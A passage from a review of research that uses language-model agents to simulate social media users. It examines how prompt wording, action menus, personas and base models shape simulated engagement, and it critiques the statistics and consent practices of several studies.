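The researchers tried to fix this by adding instructions to the prompt. Each version builds on the one before, so the results show the effect of individual sentences. The mild version includes an instruction to consider which actions the persona would take, and how many, but this had no clear effect. The moderate version adds a reminder that people "typically take a very limited number of actions on average" and an instruction to be strict about it, which lowered the average across the three feeds from 16.8 actions to 13.2. The strict version adds a reminder that the agent can end its turn, which lowered the average to 10.5.

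Telling the model to reason before acting had a much larger effect than any of these sentences. With the strict prompt and a reasoning step, the average fell to 2.1 actions. The larger model's average fell almost as low, so the reasoning step also removed most of the difference between the two models.

The mix of actions changed as well. For the smaller model, new posts fell from 28% of actions to 3%, while replies rose from 44% to 48% and likes reached 40%, about twice their share under the strict prompt alone. But agents took far fewer actions in total, so they did less of everything. New posts fell the most, from about 4.5 per turn to one every 16 turns, while replies fell from about seven per turn to one.

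The mix of posts, likes and replies matters for any study of how content spreads. When users write four posts per visit, the network fills with new material and each post gets little attention. When they mostly like and reply, a few posts stay in view for longer. A researcher who adds a sentence about realism to make agents less hyperactive therefore also changes what the other agents see.

The study has no human data for comparison, so it is unclear whether two actions for every ten posts is realistic. The agents took few actions, in line with the prompt's statement that people do little. As the researchers observe, this shows how the model represents realistic behaviour.

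They also report that the recommenders' advantage narrowed or disappeared as the prompts became stricter. For the smaller model, this is partly because there were fewer actions to compare. The Twitter recommender's lead over followed accounts was 8% with no request, 10% with the moderate request and 6% with the strict one, but the runs varied too much for the last two to be significant. With reasoning, the lead does seem to disappear. It was only 1%, and those runs were consistent enough that a lead of 8% would have been detected.

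In the study, a recommender increases activity among agents that act on impulse and are allowed enough actions, but not among agents that think first. Researchers would need to know which agents behave more like a real platform's users to tell which result applies there.

### Telling agents what other people do

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested the subtler influence of a statement about how other users normally respond. (This is a different team from the one that studied digital twins.) They simulated Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with 558 agents based on real users who had discussed the AI company DeepSeek. The agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and could read, like, repost or quote (repost with a comment). Reading was the passive option.

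The feed contained about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts. The prompt either didn't mention other users, described liking as typical (80% likes, 15% reposts and 5% quotes), or described reposting as typical (90% reposts and 10% quotes). These percentages covered only the mix of responses, not how often people respond at all. The table shows the range of results across the four feed sizes.

| What the prompt said | Likes | Reposts | Quotes |
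|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other users | 4.1–9.5% | under 0.2% | 0.7–4.2% |
| Liking is typical | 14.5–24.8% | under 0.2% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Reposting is typical | 0.1–2.9% | 1.6–5.5% | 0.3–1.1% |

In all other cases, between 73% and 98% of the total, the agents only read. They were far less active than the agents in SiliSocS, although both simulations used small Qwen models. One reason may be that their menu included reading as a reasonable passive option, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to be sure.

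The agents followed the stated norms but didn't reproduce the stated percentages. When the prompt described reposting as typical, reposts made up between 62% and 83% of responses, depending on the size of the feed. The norms also affected how often agents responded, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In the regression's reference case (the smallest feed and a post with no popularity), the odds of any response were 34% higher when liking was described as typical and 37% lower when reposting was described as typical.

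Peng and colleagues warn that a prompt without a stated norm isn't a neutral starting point. By default, their agents liked some posts, quoted a few and almost never reposted. On Weibo, a repost shows the message to new readers, while a like only raises a number. A researcher who used the default prompt to study how news spreads would therefore find that it barely spread. That result would come from how this model responds to this menu, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to change the response.

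Agents were also less likely to respond when the feed was longer. From the smallest feed to the largest, the odds of a response fell by 73% in the reference case, which the researchers consider consistent with theories of limited attention. But each observation seems to be one post shown to one agent, so the total number of responses can rise even as the rate per post falls. When liking was typical, agents responded to 27% of the posts in the smallest feed, or about two per turn, and to at least 15% in the largest, or about five per turn.

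Popularity had the strongest association with responding. In the reference case, the model's estimated chance of a response was about 6% for a post with a popularity score of zero and 86% for a post one unit higher on the logarithmic scale. Peng and colleagues describe this as consistent with a bandwagon effect, in which people like what others have liked. A simpler explanation is that every agent runs on the same language model, so a post that appeals to one agent will probably appeal to others regardless of its like count. Separating these explanations would require giving posts random like counts, as in the experiment with first likes and dislikes that OASIS repeated.

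### Function calls, PASS and a nudge to act

The simulators also differ in how an agent must state its choice. HiSim and OASIS use function calls, which are precise but require the model to fill in several arguments correctly. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), agents answer in free text but must choose exactly one of POST, REPLY, LIKE, FOLLOW, UNFOLLOW and PASS. Each of the 100 agents has a 40% chance of a turn in each of 30 rounds, and the study varies their personalities to see how this affects polarisation.

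The PASS action makes staying silent as easy as any other action, but the limit of one action per turn forces choices that real users don't face. A real user might like three friends' posts and then argue with a stranger in one visit. An agent can do only one of these things per turn, and if it usually prefers to like posts, it will rarely argue. The study measures the share of replies that go to people with opposing opinions, and this share could change if agents could also like a post on the same turn. Bin Tareaf protects the measure of opinion itself by asking agents privately what they think every five rounds instead of inferring it from their posts.

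The study tests whether its results hold when the design changes. It varies network shape, how often agents are active, memory length, feed size and temperature, but keeps the action menu the same.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the real X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. They wanted to find out what X's algorithm recommends to different kinds of people, so an agent that did too little was useless to them. GPT-4o looked at one post at a time and chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The agents never wrote posts, which limited their effect on real users.

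A recommender learns from an account's actions, so it learns nothing from an account that ignores every post. The prompt therefore encouraged agents to take at least one active step for every five posts. The software didn't enforce this, so the actual rate could have been lower.

Such a nudge would be a serious flaw in a simulation of user behaviour, because the researcher would be asking for an engagement rate of at least 20% and then measuring it. But Morosini and colleagues were auditing X. They gave accounts with the same persona different ages, genders or locations and compared what X showed them. All of these accounts had the same nudge, so it can't explain the differences in what they were shown.

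The nudge could still affect how well the audit's findings apply to X in general. In the audit, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. If a persona dislikes all five posts on its screen, a person might scroll past, but the nudged agent likes the least objectionable one or opens its replies. X may treat this as interest and recommend more posts like it. The results therefore describe what X shows to fairly active accounts, and may be less accurate for people who mostly scroll.

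| Simulation | What the agent chooses from | Number of actions | How it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSim | Five functions | One per turn | `do_nothing()` |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Eight words | One to three per round | NONE |
| Tomašević and colleagues | NONE and two random actions | One to ten per round | NONE |
| SiliSocS | Posting, liking, replying and reposting | Up to 12 or 20 per turn | Ends its turn |
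| Peng and colleagues | Read, like, repost or quote | Apparently one per post | Read |
| Bin Tareaf | Six actions, in free text | One per turn | PASS |
| Morosini and colleagues | Like, follow, read replies or ignore | At least one per five posts, by request | Ignore |

Engagement rates from these systems can't be compared directly with each other. Even the option to stay silent has different names, and a language model may well respond differently to "read", which suggests a worthwhile activity, than to "ignore", which sounds like a rejection.

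The length of the answer could also affect which action a model chooses. Peng and colleagues note that a quote requires the model to write something and a repost doesn't, and that in earlier research, models preferred longer text when judging answers. This might explain why their agents quoted more often than they reposted when the prompt included nothing about norms. They suggest testing this by limiting the length of quotes or supplying ready-made ones.

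### How a limit changes the measured rate

A small example shows how much these rules alone can change behaviour. Suppose 100 agents each see ten posts, first in feed A and then in feed B. The table shows how many posts they would respond to if there were no limits on their actions.

| Number of agents | Responses in feed A | Responses in feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
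| 10 | 8 | 10 |

The agents make 130 responses to the 1,000 posts in feed A, an engagement rate of 13%. In feed B they make 160, or 16%. The researcher then changes the rules, and the agents still follow their preferences as far as the new rules allow.

| Rule | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 13% | 16% |
| At most three responses | 8% | 8% |
| No do-nothing option, so at least one response | 19% | 22% |
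| At least one response per five posts | 27% | 30% |
| Exactly one response | 10% | 10% |

A limit of three completely hides the difference between the feeds, because feed B affects only agents who already want to respond at least three times. The same thing happened in SiliSocS with the limit of 12. Lowering the limit affects some agents more than others, so it also makes the population look more uniform than it is.

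Removing the do-nothing option raises both rates by six points. The gap between the feeds stays at three points, but feed B's relative advantage falls from 23% to 16%, and the share of agents who respond to something rises from 40% to 100%. Requiring one response per five posts roughly doubles both rates.

Under the last rule, the result is 10% regardless of the agents' preferences, and it would be the same for a program that picks posts at random. The researcher can learn only from which posts the agents choose. The 2023 Amsterdam experiment had a rule of this kind, requiring each selected agent to share exactly one news story.

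Real agents may not keep fixed preferences as these do. If the prompt mentions a limit of 20, the model could treat it as a hint about how much activity is normal. To check for this, a researcher could enforce the limit in the software without mentioning it in the prompt, and compare the results.

### The order and wording of the options

The clearest tests of wording are SiliSocS's added sentences about realism and the Weibo statements about what other people do, both already described. SiliSocS also tested three versions of the instruction to choose an action, which encouraged the agent to reason carefully in keeping with its persona, react impulsively, or seek a large audience. How distinct the agents' posts were from one another varied more across these versions than between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o.

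These experiments vary the instructions around the menu but not the order of its options. Order could matter, because language models sometimes change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. Y Social's default code lists NEWS first and NONE last. If a model slightly favours the top of the list, the simulated users will share more news, which will look like an interest in current affairs.

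The Voat simulation may already contain the data to check whether an action's position on the menu affects how often agents choose it. Its menus change every turn, and in the published example of an agent's day, COMMENT comes first on one menu and second on two others. If the software recorded the menus along with the choices, anyone could compare how often agents chose COMMENT in each position. But NONE comes last on all four menus in that example, so testing whether its position discourages silence would probably require new runs with the options shuffled.

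## Agents modelled on particular people and accounts

The strictest test of a simulated user is a comparison with the person it imitates. HiSim's agents predicted the real accounts' choices less well than a program that always retweets would have. Three later studies give the model more information about each person. The first uses a questionnaire, the second a set of past replies, and the third a profile and memories drawn from about 950 recorded actions per account.

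### MOSAIC: 204 people and 204 agents

For *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) recruited 204 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants gave their age, income, religion and politics, as well as their hobbies, the places they had lived, important life events and what they value in a friend. A program put each answer into a template sentence and joined the sentences into a persona for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

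Each person and the matching agent then saw the same 30 posts, three of them false news, and could like, dislike, comment on or share each one. The table compares the people with the agents. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published differences and test statistics assuming the 30 posts are the sample.

| | Average difference per post | p-value | Differences that fit the data |
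|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | People gave 2.17 more | 0.19 | People gave 1.1 fewer to 5.4 more |
| Comments | Agents wrote 1.87 more | 0.30 | Agents wrote 1.7 fewer to 5.4 more |
| Shares | People shared 0.80 more | 0.04 | People shared 0.04 to 1.6 more |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents "closely mirror" people, mainly because the differences in likes and comments are not statistically significant. But a p-value of 0.19 means only that a gap this large would turn up about one time in five if people and agents liked posts equally often. It doesn't show that they do, and the study can't rule out a gap of five likes per post. Nonsignificant results are most likely in small, noisy studies, so a test with only five posts would probably have found no significant differences at all.

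To show equivalence, researchers would choose in advance the largest gap they would ignore, say one like per post, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The gap measured here is more than two likes per post, so it would fail that test.

The comparison also uses totals, in which errors for individual agents can cancel out, so it doesn't test whether each agent behaves like the person it is modelled on. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the agents as "accurately modeling individual engagement patterns".

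They also compared people and agents within 52 demographic groups. They reported a significant difference in likes, comments or shares for 14 groups, although their appendix lists only 13.

| | Groups that differed |
|---|---|
| Age | 25–34 (shares) |
| Gender | Men (likes and shares) |
| Religion | Hindus (likes), Muslims (shares) |
| Ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino and Black (shares), Asian (comments) |
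| Education | Secondary (shares), doctorate (likes) |
| Income | $10,000–20,000 (comments), $70,000–80,000 (likes) |
| Politics | Conservative (shares), very conservative (likes) |

With three tests per group, about seven of the 52 groups would show a difference by chance even if the agents were perfect. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but the test can't identify which. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents more accurately imitate the groups best represented in the training data. Men don't fit this explanation, and some small groups may show no difference only because they had too few members to reveal one, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Both conservative groups showed differences while moderates and liberals did not, which fits Pew's finding that digital twins are especially inaccurate for Republicans.

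In this test the agents had only their personas. The full MOSAIC simulator adds memories, new posts and a feed of up to 15 posts from followed accounts and 10 from others, so the comparison with people doesn't validate those parts. Unusually, the memory score doesn't depend on the post the agent is reading. The software multiplies a memory's importance by a freshness value that falls by 0.1 a day, and drops the memory when the result is below 0.3. Importance starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each word in the memory from a list that includes "love", "failed" and "friend". A memory with none of the listed words lasts four days, and one with two of them lasts nearly six.

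The full simulator's agents also behave unlike people in some ways. Earlier research found that false news spreads faster than true news on social media, but without fact-checking, the GPT-4o agents averaged 0.77 likes, comments and shares per true post and 0.24 per false one. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to pass on doubtful claims. In a separate run with 161 agents, flagging a post made up 25% of recorded actions and liking one made up 10%.

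### Training a model on what users wrote

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, used messages about American and German politics posted on X in the first half of 2023. Unlike questionnaire answers, these messages show how someone writes. The researchers removed retweets, messages with links and anything shorter than 32 characters, then kept only the most active users.

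The model had two writing tasks. One was to write a politician's post, given the topic and the politician's name and party. The other was to write an ordinary user's reply to a post, given examples of that user's earlier replies.

They ran each task with two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The first had only the prompt. They fine-tuned the second by training its parameters further on real posts and replies. The table gives the prompted score, then the fine-tuned one. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, the share of the model's words and short phrases that also appear in the real message. A length ratio of 1 means the two messages are equally long. The last column measures how far apart they are in meaning, so lower is better.

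| | BLEU | Length ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 1.63 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.46 |
| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 1.32 → 0.92 | 2.01 → 1.43 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 1.14 → 1.02 | 2.53 → 1.50 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 1.96 → 0.79 | 3.86 → 2.89 |

Fine-tuning helped most with English replies. It failed with German replies, where the BLEU score stayed close to zero and varied between runs by more than its average. The prompted German replies were twice as long as the real ones, and the fine-tuned ones were a fifth too short. Münker and colleagues think the main reason is that the model's original training data contained far more English. The amount of fine-tuning data may also have mattered, since they collected 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones before filtering.

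It isn't clear how much of the best score, 0.239, comes from sounding like the particular user, because there is no comparison with how two strangers' replies to the same post would score against each other. HiSim's text scores lack the same comparison.

### Will this user reply?

Münker and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It compares a numerical summary of the post with summaries of the user's past interactions. On 1,000 test cases per language, half of them real replies, its average F1 score was 0.972 in English and 0.703 in German.

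The "ignored" cases behind the almost perfect English score are guesses. The researchers assumed that a user who hadn't commented on a post in their collection had decided not to, but many of those users probably never saw the post. If someone only replies to posts about immigration, the classifier could score well by recognising the subject, without learning which immigration posts that person reads without replying.

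The even split also makes the task easier than running an agent. Suppose a user sees 10,000 posts and replies to 100. At the English error rates, the classifier would catch 97 of those replies but would also predict replies to 277 posts that the user ignored. An agent that followed these predictions would reply almost four times as often as the user. At the German error rates, it would reply about 3,700 times. A modeller could require more confidence before the agent replies, but the agent would then miss more of the user's real replies.

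### A biography or thirty replies

Most simulators describe the user in words, so it matters whether a description works as well as the user's own messages. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters. A much larger model read a user's replies and wrote a short biography covering background, language, worldview and habits. The smaller models then predicted the user's next reply from the biography, from up to 29 earlier replies with the posts they answered, from both, or from neither.

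The replies helped more than the biography, and adding the biography to the fine-tuned models made no useful difference. This makes sense because the biography came from the same replies. A summary can describe a user as sarcastic and brief, but the replies also show what the sarcasm sounds like and which subjects prompt it.

The researchers fine-tuned on 3,800 users per language and tested on 650 others, so the models had to infer what each new user was like from the examples in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with both a biography and a history, before and after fine-tuning. The distance measure differs from the one Münker and colleagues used.

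| | BLEU | Length ratio | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 → 0.083 | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 → 0.095 | 1.21 → 0.92 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 → 0.009 | 1.29 → 0.90 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the generated comments closer in length to real comments but further in meaning from what the user had written. The same can happen in English. One user answered "Story of my life" to a complaint about a meeting that could have been an email. The model without fine-tuning wrote that it was annoying, and the fine-tuned model told the author to be grateful for having a job. The fine-tuned reply sounds much more like social media, but its attitude is the opposite of the real user's.

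### Traits, memories and a thread

In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to predict whom a user responds to and how, as well as what the user writes. Their data contain 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. In each test, the model receives a thread in which the user acted. It picks the post or comment that the user responded to, then decides whether the response was a comment, a like or a repost, and writes the text if it was a comment.

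The prompt contains three kinds of evidence about the user:

- A profile scores 41 traits. Of these, 22 are general, such as extraversion, respect for tradition and belief in fairness, and 19 concern online life, such as anger, trolling and how often the user reposts. A language model infers them all from the user's earlier history.
- Five memories are past actions whose wording best matches the thread. The search compares words rather than meanings, so a discussion of bus fares could miss an old complaint about "public transport".
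- The thread supplies the visible post and comments.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in two stages. They first fine-tuned the models on users' real actions and on another model's explanations of how each action connected to the user's profile and memories. They then used pairs of answers to the same situation to train the models to prefer the answer that a judge model had rated as more faithful.

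The test users did not appear in the model's training data. Every model in the table was given the same profile, memories and thread. An automatic judge scored comment quality out of 100.

| | Right target | Right action | Comment quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 47.9% | 56.6% | 44.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 63.7% | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% | 54.3 |
| PsyMemBehav 27B | 65.3% | 71.4% | 59.7 |

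The trained model beats the untrained Qwen by 17 points on the target and 15 on the action. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller and partly reflects the training, which GPT-5.4 didn't have. Zhang and colleagues report no majority-class baseline, so it isn't clear how well a program that always answered "comment" would do. Reddit doesn't normally reveal who voted for what, so its recorded actions are presumably almost all comments, and a model might get many of them right just by recognising the platform.

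The next table shows how many points each component added for the smaller 9B model. The last four rows show how much the scores fell when the researchers removed a component from the model after the first stage of training. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Component | Target | Action | Comment quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on explained actions | 7.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Then training on preferred answers | 1.6 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
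| General traits | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Online traits | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Picking out the relevant traits and memories first | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning about the target and action | 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The psychological traits thus contribute much less to the choice of action than the paper's title suggests. Each group of traits adds about one point, which could be noise, since there are no margins of error. The reasoning steps help only after training. When the researchers prompted the untrained 9B model to reason, its action accuracy fell from 51.6% to 47.3%.

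Memory is the least tested component. The researchers varied the number of memories and found that five worked best, but they didn't report results for a version with none, so the experiment can't show how much real past messages help beyond a list of traits.

When several of these agents continue a real thread together, they still reply back and forth too often. In real threads, 4.3% of the pairs of users who interacted had each replied to the other, compared with 12.1% for PsyMemBehav, 18.2% for GPT-5.4 and 44.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents also take sides too often. In one thread, 83% of the real comments were neutral, compared with 70% of PsyMemBehav's and 44% of GPT-5.4's.

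*PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of training, with less clear results. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Twitter data in two similar stages. The trained model predicted users' actions with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the same model with only a prompt and 58.3% for a version without user profiles. But the standard deviations were between 20 and 30 points, so these differences could easily be chance. Either stage of training alone gave a lower score than no training.

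### What a posting history leaves out

A person's account history shows how they write, which subjects they return to and whom they reply to, while whoever creates a synthetic profile has to guess these. But the history contains only what the platform recorded, so it mostly leaves out reading, which is most of what people do on social media.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, like HiSim's Twitter data, has no record of what users saw and ignored. *SoMe* (2025), another benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if a given user performed a given action on a post, and the correct answer can be "no". This is closer to the decision an agent faces, although a "no" is only informative if the user saw the post. The field experiments on ranking used browser extensions to change what appeared on the screen, and a similar extension could record it.

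The log also leaves out users' lives away from the platform. A nurse may reply angrily to a post about hospital waiting times after a bad shift and ignore a similar post a week later. The two posts look almost the same in the log, and nothing in the nurse's earlier replies would explain why only one got a response. Schwager and colleagues say such unseen influences are one reason all their scores are low. A longer history wouldn't fix this, though an interview or questionnaire might record the person's job.

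People who never post have no posting history for an agent to copy. Münker and colleagues kept only the most active users, Schwager and colleagues required at least four replies, and Zhang and colleagues favoured accounts with long records. A network built from these data would consist almost entirely of people who post often. MOSAIC's questionnaire has an advantage here because people who read regularly but never post can still fill it in.

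### Who agreed to this?

MOSAIC's participants volunteered for a paid survey, and an ethics board approved the study. The X users whom Münker and colleagues copied had posted publicly, but none of them had agreed to let a model learn to write like them. The researchers warn that such a model could produce convincing posts that the person never wrote, which others could use to impersonate the person or damage their reputation. They therefore published neither the data nor the trained models, which protects the users but prevents other researchers from checking the results.

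They also argue that invented personas can't avoid the problem, because a researcher has to compare a persona with real people to prove it is realistic, and one that passes is again a close copy of someone. This argument overlooks volunteers, who could donate their posting histories as MOSAIC's participants donated their answers. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and their histories would still include posts by people who hadn't agreed.

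Zhang and colleagues replaced usernames with random codes and plan to release their data and models once their paper is accepted. The codes offer weak protection because anyone can search for the exact words of a public comment. The profiles add a risk beyond that of the comments themselves, because they contain a model's estimates of each user's anxiety, anger and tendency to troll. Zhang and colleagues stress that these estimates are not validated psychological measurements, but even a wrong score could embarrass a user who was identified.

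### A whole network of agents

Chirper.ai, a public social network in which every account is an agent, builds its agents from short descriptions instead of copying individuals. A person writes the description, a language model expands it into a backstory, and the agent then runs by itself. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), each agent has a memory of its past actions and repeatedly chooses from a menu that includes posting, searching, liking, disliking, replying and following.

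*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 65,856 of these agents, which had written 7.8 million posts and comments, to 177,355 accounts on the largest server of Mastodon, a network similar to Twitter. The Mastodon accounts wrote 16.1 million posts in 2024, and declared bots wrote about a quarter of those. No agent has a human counterpart, and the two sites differ in languages, customs and purpose, so the comparison can show how the two populations differ but not why.

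| | Chirper agents | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of posts up to 80 tokens | 42.3 tokens | 29.9 tokens (people) |
| Posts with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% (all accounts) |
| Posts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% (all accounts) |
| Average share of an account's posts that reveal something personal | 42% | 23% (people) |
| Posts rated as harassment | 1.5% | 0.4% (bots) |

Zhu and colleagues found that the agents made 232,858 mentions of accounts outside the dataset, and 99.83% of those accounts did not exist. Their summary overstates the problem by applying this percentage to all mentions, when about 2.4 million of the agents' posts and comments contain a mention.

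The personal details that agents reveal tend to match their descriptions, especially on education and location. The salience problem may explain this if every prompt mentions the agent's home town, as every prompt in the Amsterdam simulation mentioned the hatred of the NRA.

Of the agents with inoffensive descriptions, 31% still produced abusive content. On average, 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. Abusive comments were also closer in meaning to the posts they answered when those posts were abusive, so the agents may partly have been copying what they had just read.

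Zhu and colleagues also tried seven automatic methods for detecting machine-written text. None scored above 0.67 at separating agents from people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that the agents write like people, because the methods relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model. In this data, an account's habit of mentioning others may be a better clue to whether it is an agent than its prose.

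## Whether persona, model or prompt wording drives the result

What a simulated user does depends on its base model, its persona and the wording of the rest of the prompt. Most of the simulators described so far run every agent on the same base model, so their results can't show which behavior comes from the model and which from the personas. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, put several models into one network and swapped them between personas to see whether the model or the persona had more influence on an agent's popularity.

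### Swapping the model behind a persona

Their simulator is adapted from OASIS. Each persona consists of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts, all copied from an account on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. On its turn, an agent sees a summary of its recent activity and a feed of 20 posts. It can write a post, comment on one, or open a discussion to read it before posting or commenting.

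The agents ran on five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters: gpt-oss, Qwen3, Magistral Small, GLM-4 and Gemma 4. In a network with four models, the researchers split 40 personas into four groups of ten and gave each group a model. In the next run, they kept the personas the same and moved the models to different groups. The persona explains its popularity if it is popular whichever model plays it, while the model explains it if popularity follows that model from group to group. The researchers simulated 214 networks, of which 100 had two models, 90 had three and 24 had four.

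Every agent published one post before the run began, so no model had a head start. The software also paused posting by a model's agents when they exceeded their share of posts by more than five percentage points.

To measure who commented on whom, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the comments that agents on model *X* left for agents on model *Y* with the number expected if everyone commented at random:

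$$H_{X \to Y} = \frac{\text{observed share of all comments}}{\text{expected share}} - 1, \qquad \text{expected share} = \frac{n_X}{n} \cdot \frac{n_Y}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of agents in the network, and $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers running on each model. (If *X* and *Y* are the same model, $n_Y$ is one lower, because comments on an agent's own posts don't count.) With ten agents on each of four models, the expected share of comments from Magistral to gpt-oss is 10/40 × 10/39, or 6.41%. Suppose 124 of 1,000 comments go from Magistral agents to gpt-oss agents. The excess engagement is then 0.124/0.0641 − 1, or about 0.93, which is 93% more comments than expected by chance.

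That is also the average score that gpt-oss received from the other models in the four-model networks. Qwen3 scored 0.12, GLM-4 −0.45 and Magistral −0.70. The gpt-oss agents made up a quarter of the population and received roughly half of the comments. In the runs that allow the comparison, the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

The main result is how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explains. If all agents on the same model received the same number of comments per post, the choice of model would explain 100% of it.

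| Models in the network | Base model | Persona | Base model, new data | Persona, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

The last two columns show how well each factor predicted the results for agents that the researchers left out of the calculation. A negative figure means the prediction was worse than guessing the average for everyone. Persona and model predict equally well when there are two models, but persona has no predictive value when there are four. The 5.6% of variation that persona explains with four models is close to what chance would give, because sorting 838 random numbers into 43 groups, one per persona, would explain about 5% of their variation.

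### Why the model's share grows

Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that the base model matters more as networks become more mixed. The trend is real in their data, but much of it may come from which models were in the network. All 24 four-model runs included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular models, while only one of the ten possible pairings in the two-model runs combined them. Whether an agent runs on gpt-oss explains 28.8% of the variation with four models, so most of the 31.7% explained by the base model comes from one unusual model.

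Some of the growth in excess engagement also comes from how it is calculated. If each comment were always twice as likely to go to a given gpt-oss agent as to a given agent on any other model, the formula would give about 0.33 with two models, 0.50 with three and 0.60 with four. The measured averages were 0.27, 0.48 and 0.93, so only the four-model average is well above what a constant preference would produce.

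The preference seems to come from the writing. A simple classifier using words and letter sequences identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time. Adding an agent's model to predictions based on the style and length of its posts improved them by only 0.1 percentage points. Because gpt-oss writes long posts, adjusting for length cuts its lead in the four-model networks by about half.

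A model's popularity also depends on the design of the platform. When the researchers removed the limit on posting, GLM-4 agents wrote 74–83% of all posts, and in a three-model network the excess engagement with gpt-oss fell from 0.27 to −0.52. When every agent saw the same ranked feed instead of a partly random one, Qwen3 agents no longer preferred gpt-oss. These extra runs used a single random seed, so their results are less certain than the main result.

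### What Moltbook personas leave out

The share of variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies. The Moltbook personas describe AI accounts, and those published as examples write about security audits, digital currencies and the economics of AI agents. One is an "agent economy analyst", and another is an autonomous agent that looks for "real-time market alpha". If the personas had included a retired nurse, a football fan and a member of parliament, persona might have explained far more of the variation. The audience may also have favoured gpt-oss, whose most distinctive phrases include "audit trail" and "merkle root", a term from blockchain technology.

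The five models were all mid-sized, and they differed in how clearly they expressed a persona. A classifier picked the right persona 51% of the time from Gemma 4's writing and 22% of the time from Qwen3's, compared with about 2% by chance. The study didn't include larger models, which may express personas more or less clearly.

A more basic limit is that the analysis detects a persona's influence only if the persona makes an agent more or less popular overall. Imagine a network of ten gardeners and ten cyclists who comment only on posts by their own group. Persona determines which group receives each comment, but if both groups comment equally often, everyone receives about the same number of comments and persona explains 0% of the variation in popularity. To detect that kind of influence, the researchers would have to compare each commenter's persona with the post author's, as they did for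 base models.

The finding therefore doesn't show that personas are useless in HiSim or on the Amsterdam platform. When all agents share a model, the model can't explain why they behave differently from one another. It can still make all of them more or less talkative, polite or partisan, but detecting that influence requires repeating the simulation with another model.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

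Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked a narrower question with a known answer. Upworthy, an American website famous for catchy headlines, used to show different headlines for the same story to different visitors and count the clicks. From 1,695 of these tests, Maiorano selected the 190 in which one headline clearly beat all the others.

A language model then rated how likely a reader would be to click on each headline, from 0 to 1. In one version, the model played ten fixed personas, written with the demographics of American social media users in mind, and rated each headline three times as each persona, for a total of 30 ratings. In the other, it rated each headline 30 times as a generic reader. The prediction was the headline with the highest average rating. For each model, 188 tests had a complete set of ratings.

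| | Generic reader | Ten personas | Generic reader's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner picked, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.8% | 39.1% | 15.7 points (7.1 to 24.0) |
| Winner picked, GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 42.0% | 19.7 points (10.6 to 28.7) |
| Rank agreement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.336 | 0.082 | 0.222 (0.061 to 0.385) |
| Rank agreement, GPT-4.1 | 0.345 | 0.088 | 0.257 (0.119 to 0.391) |

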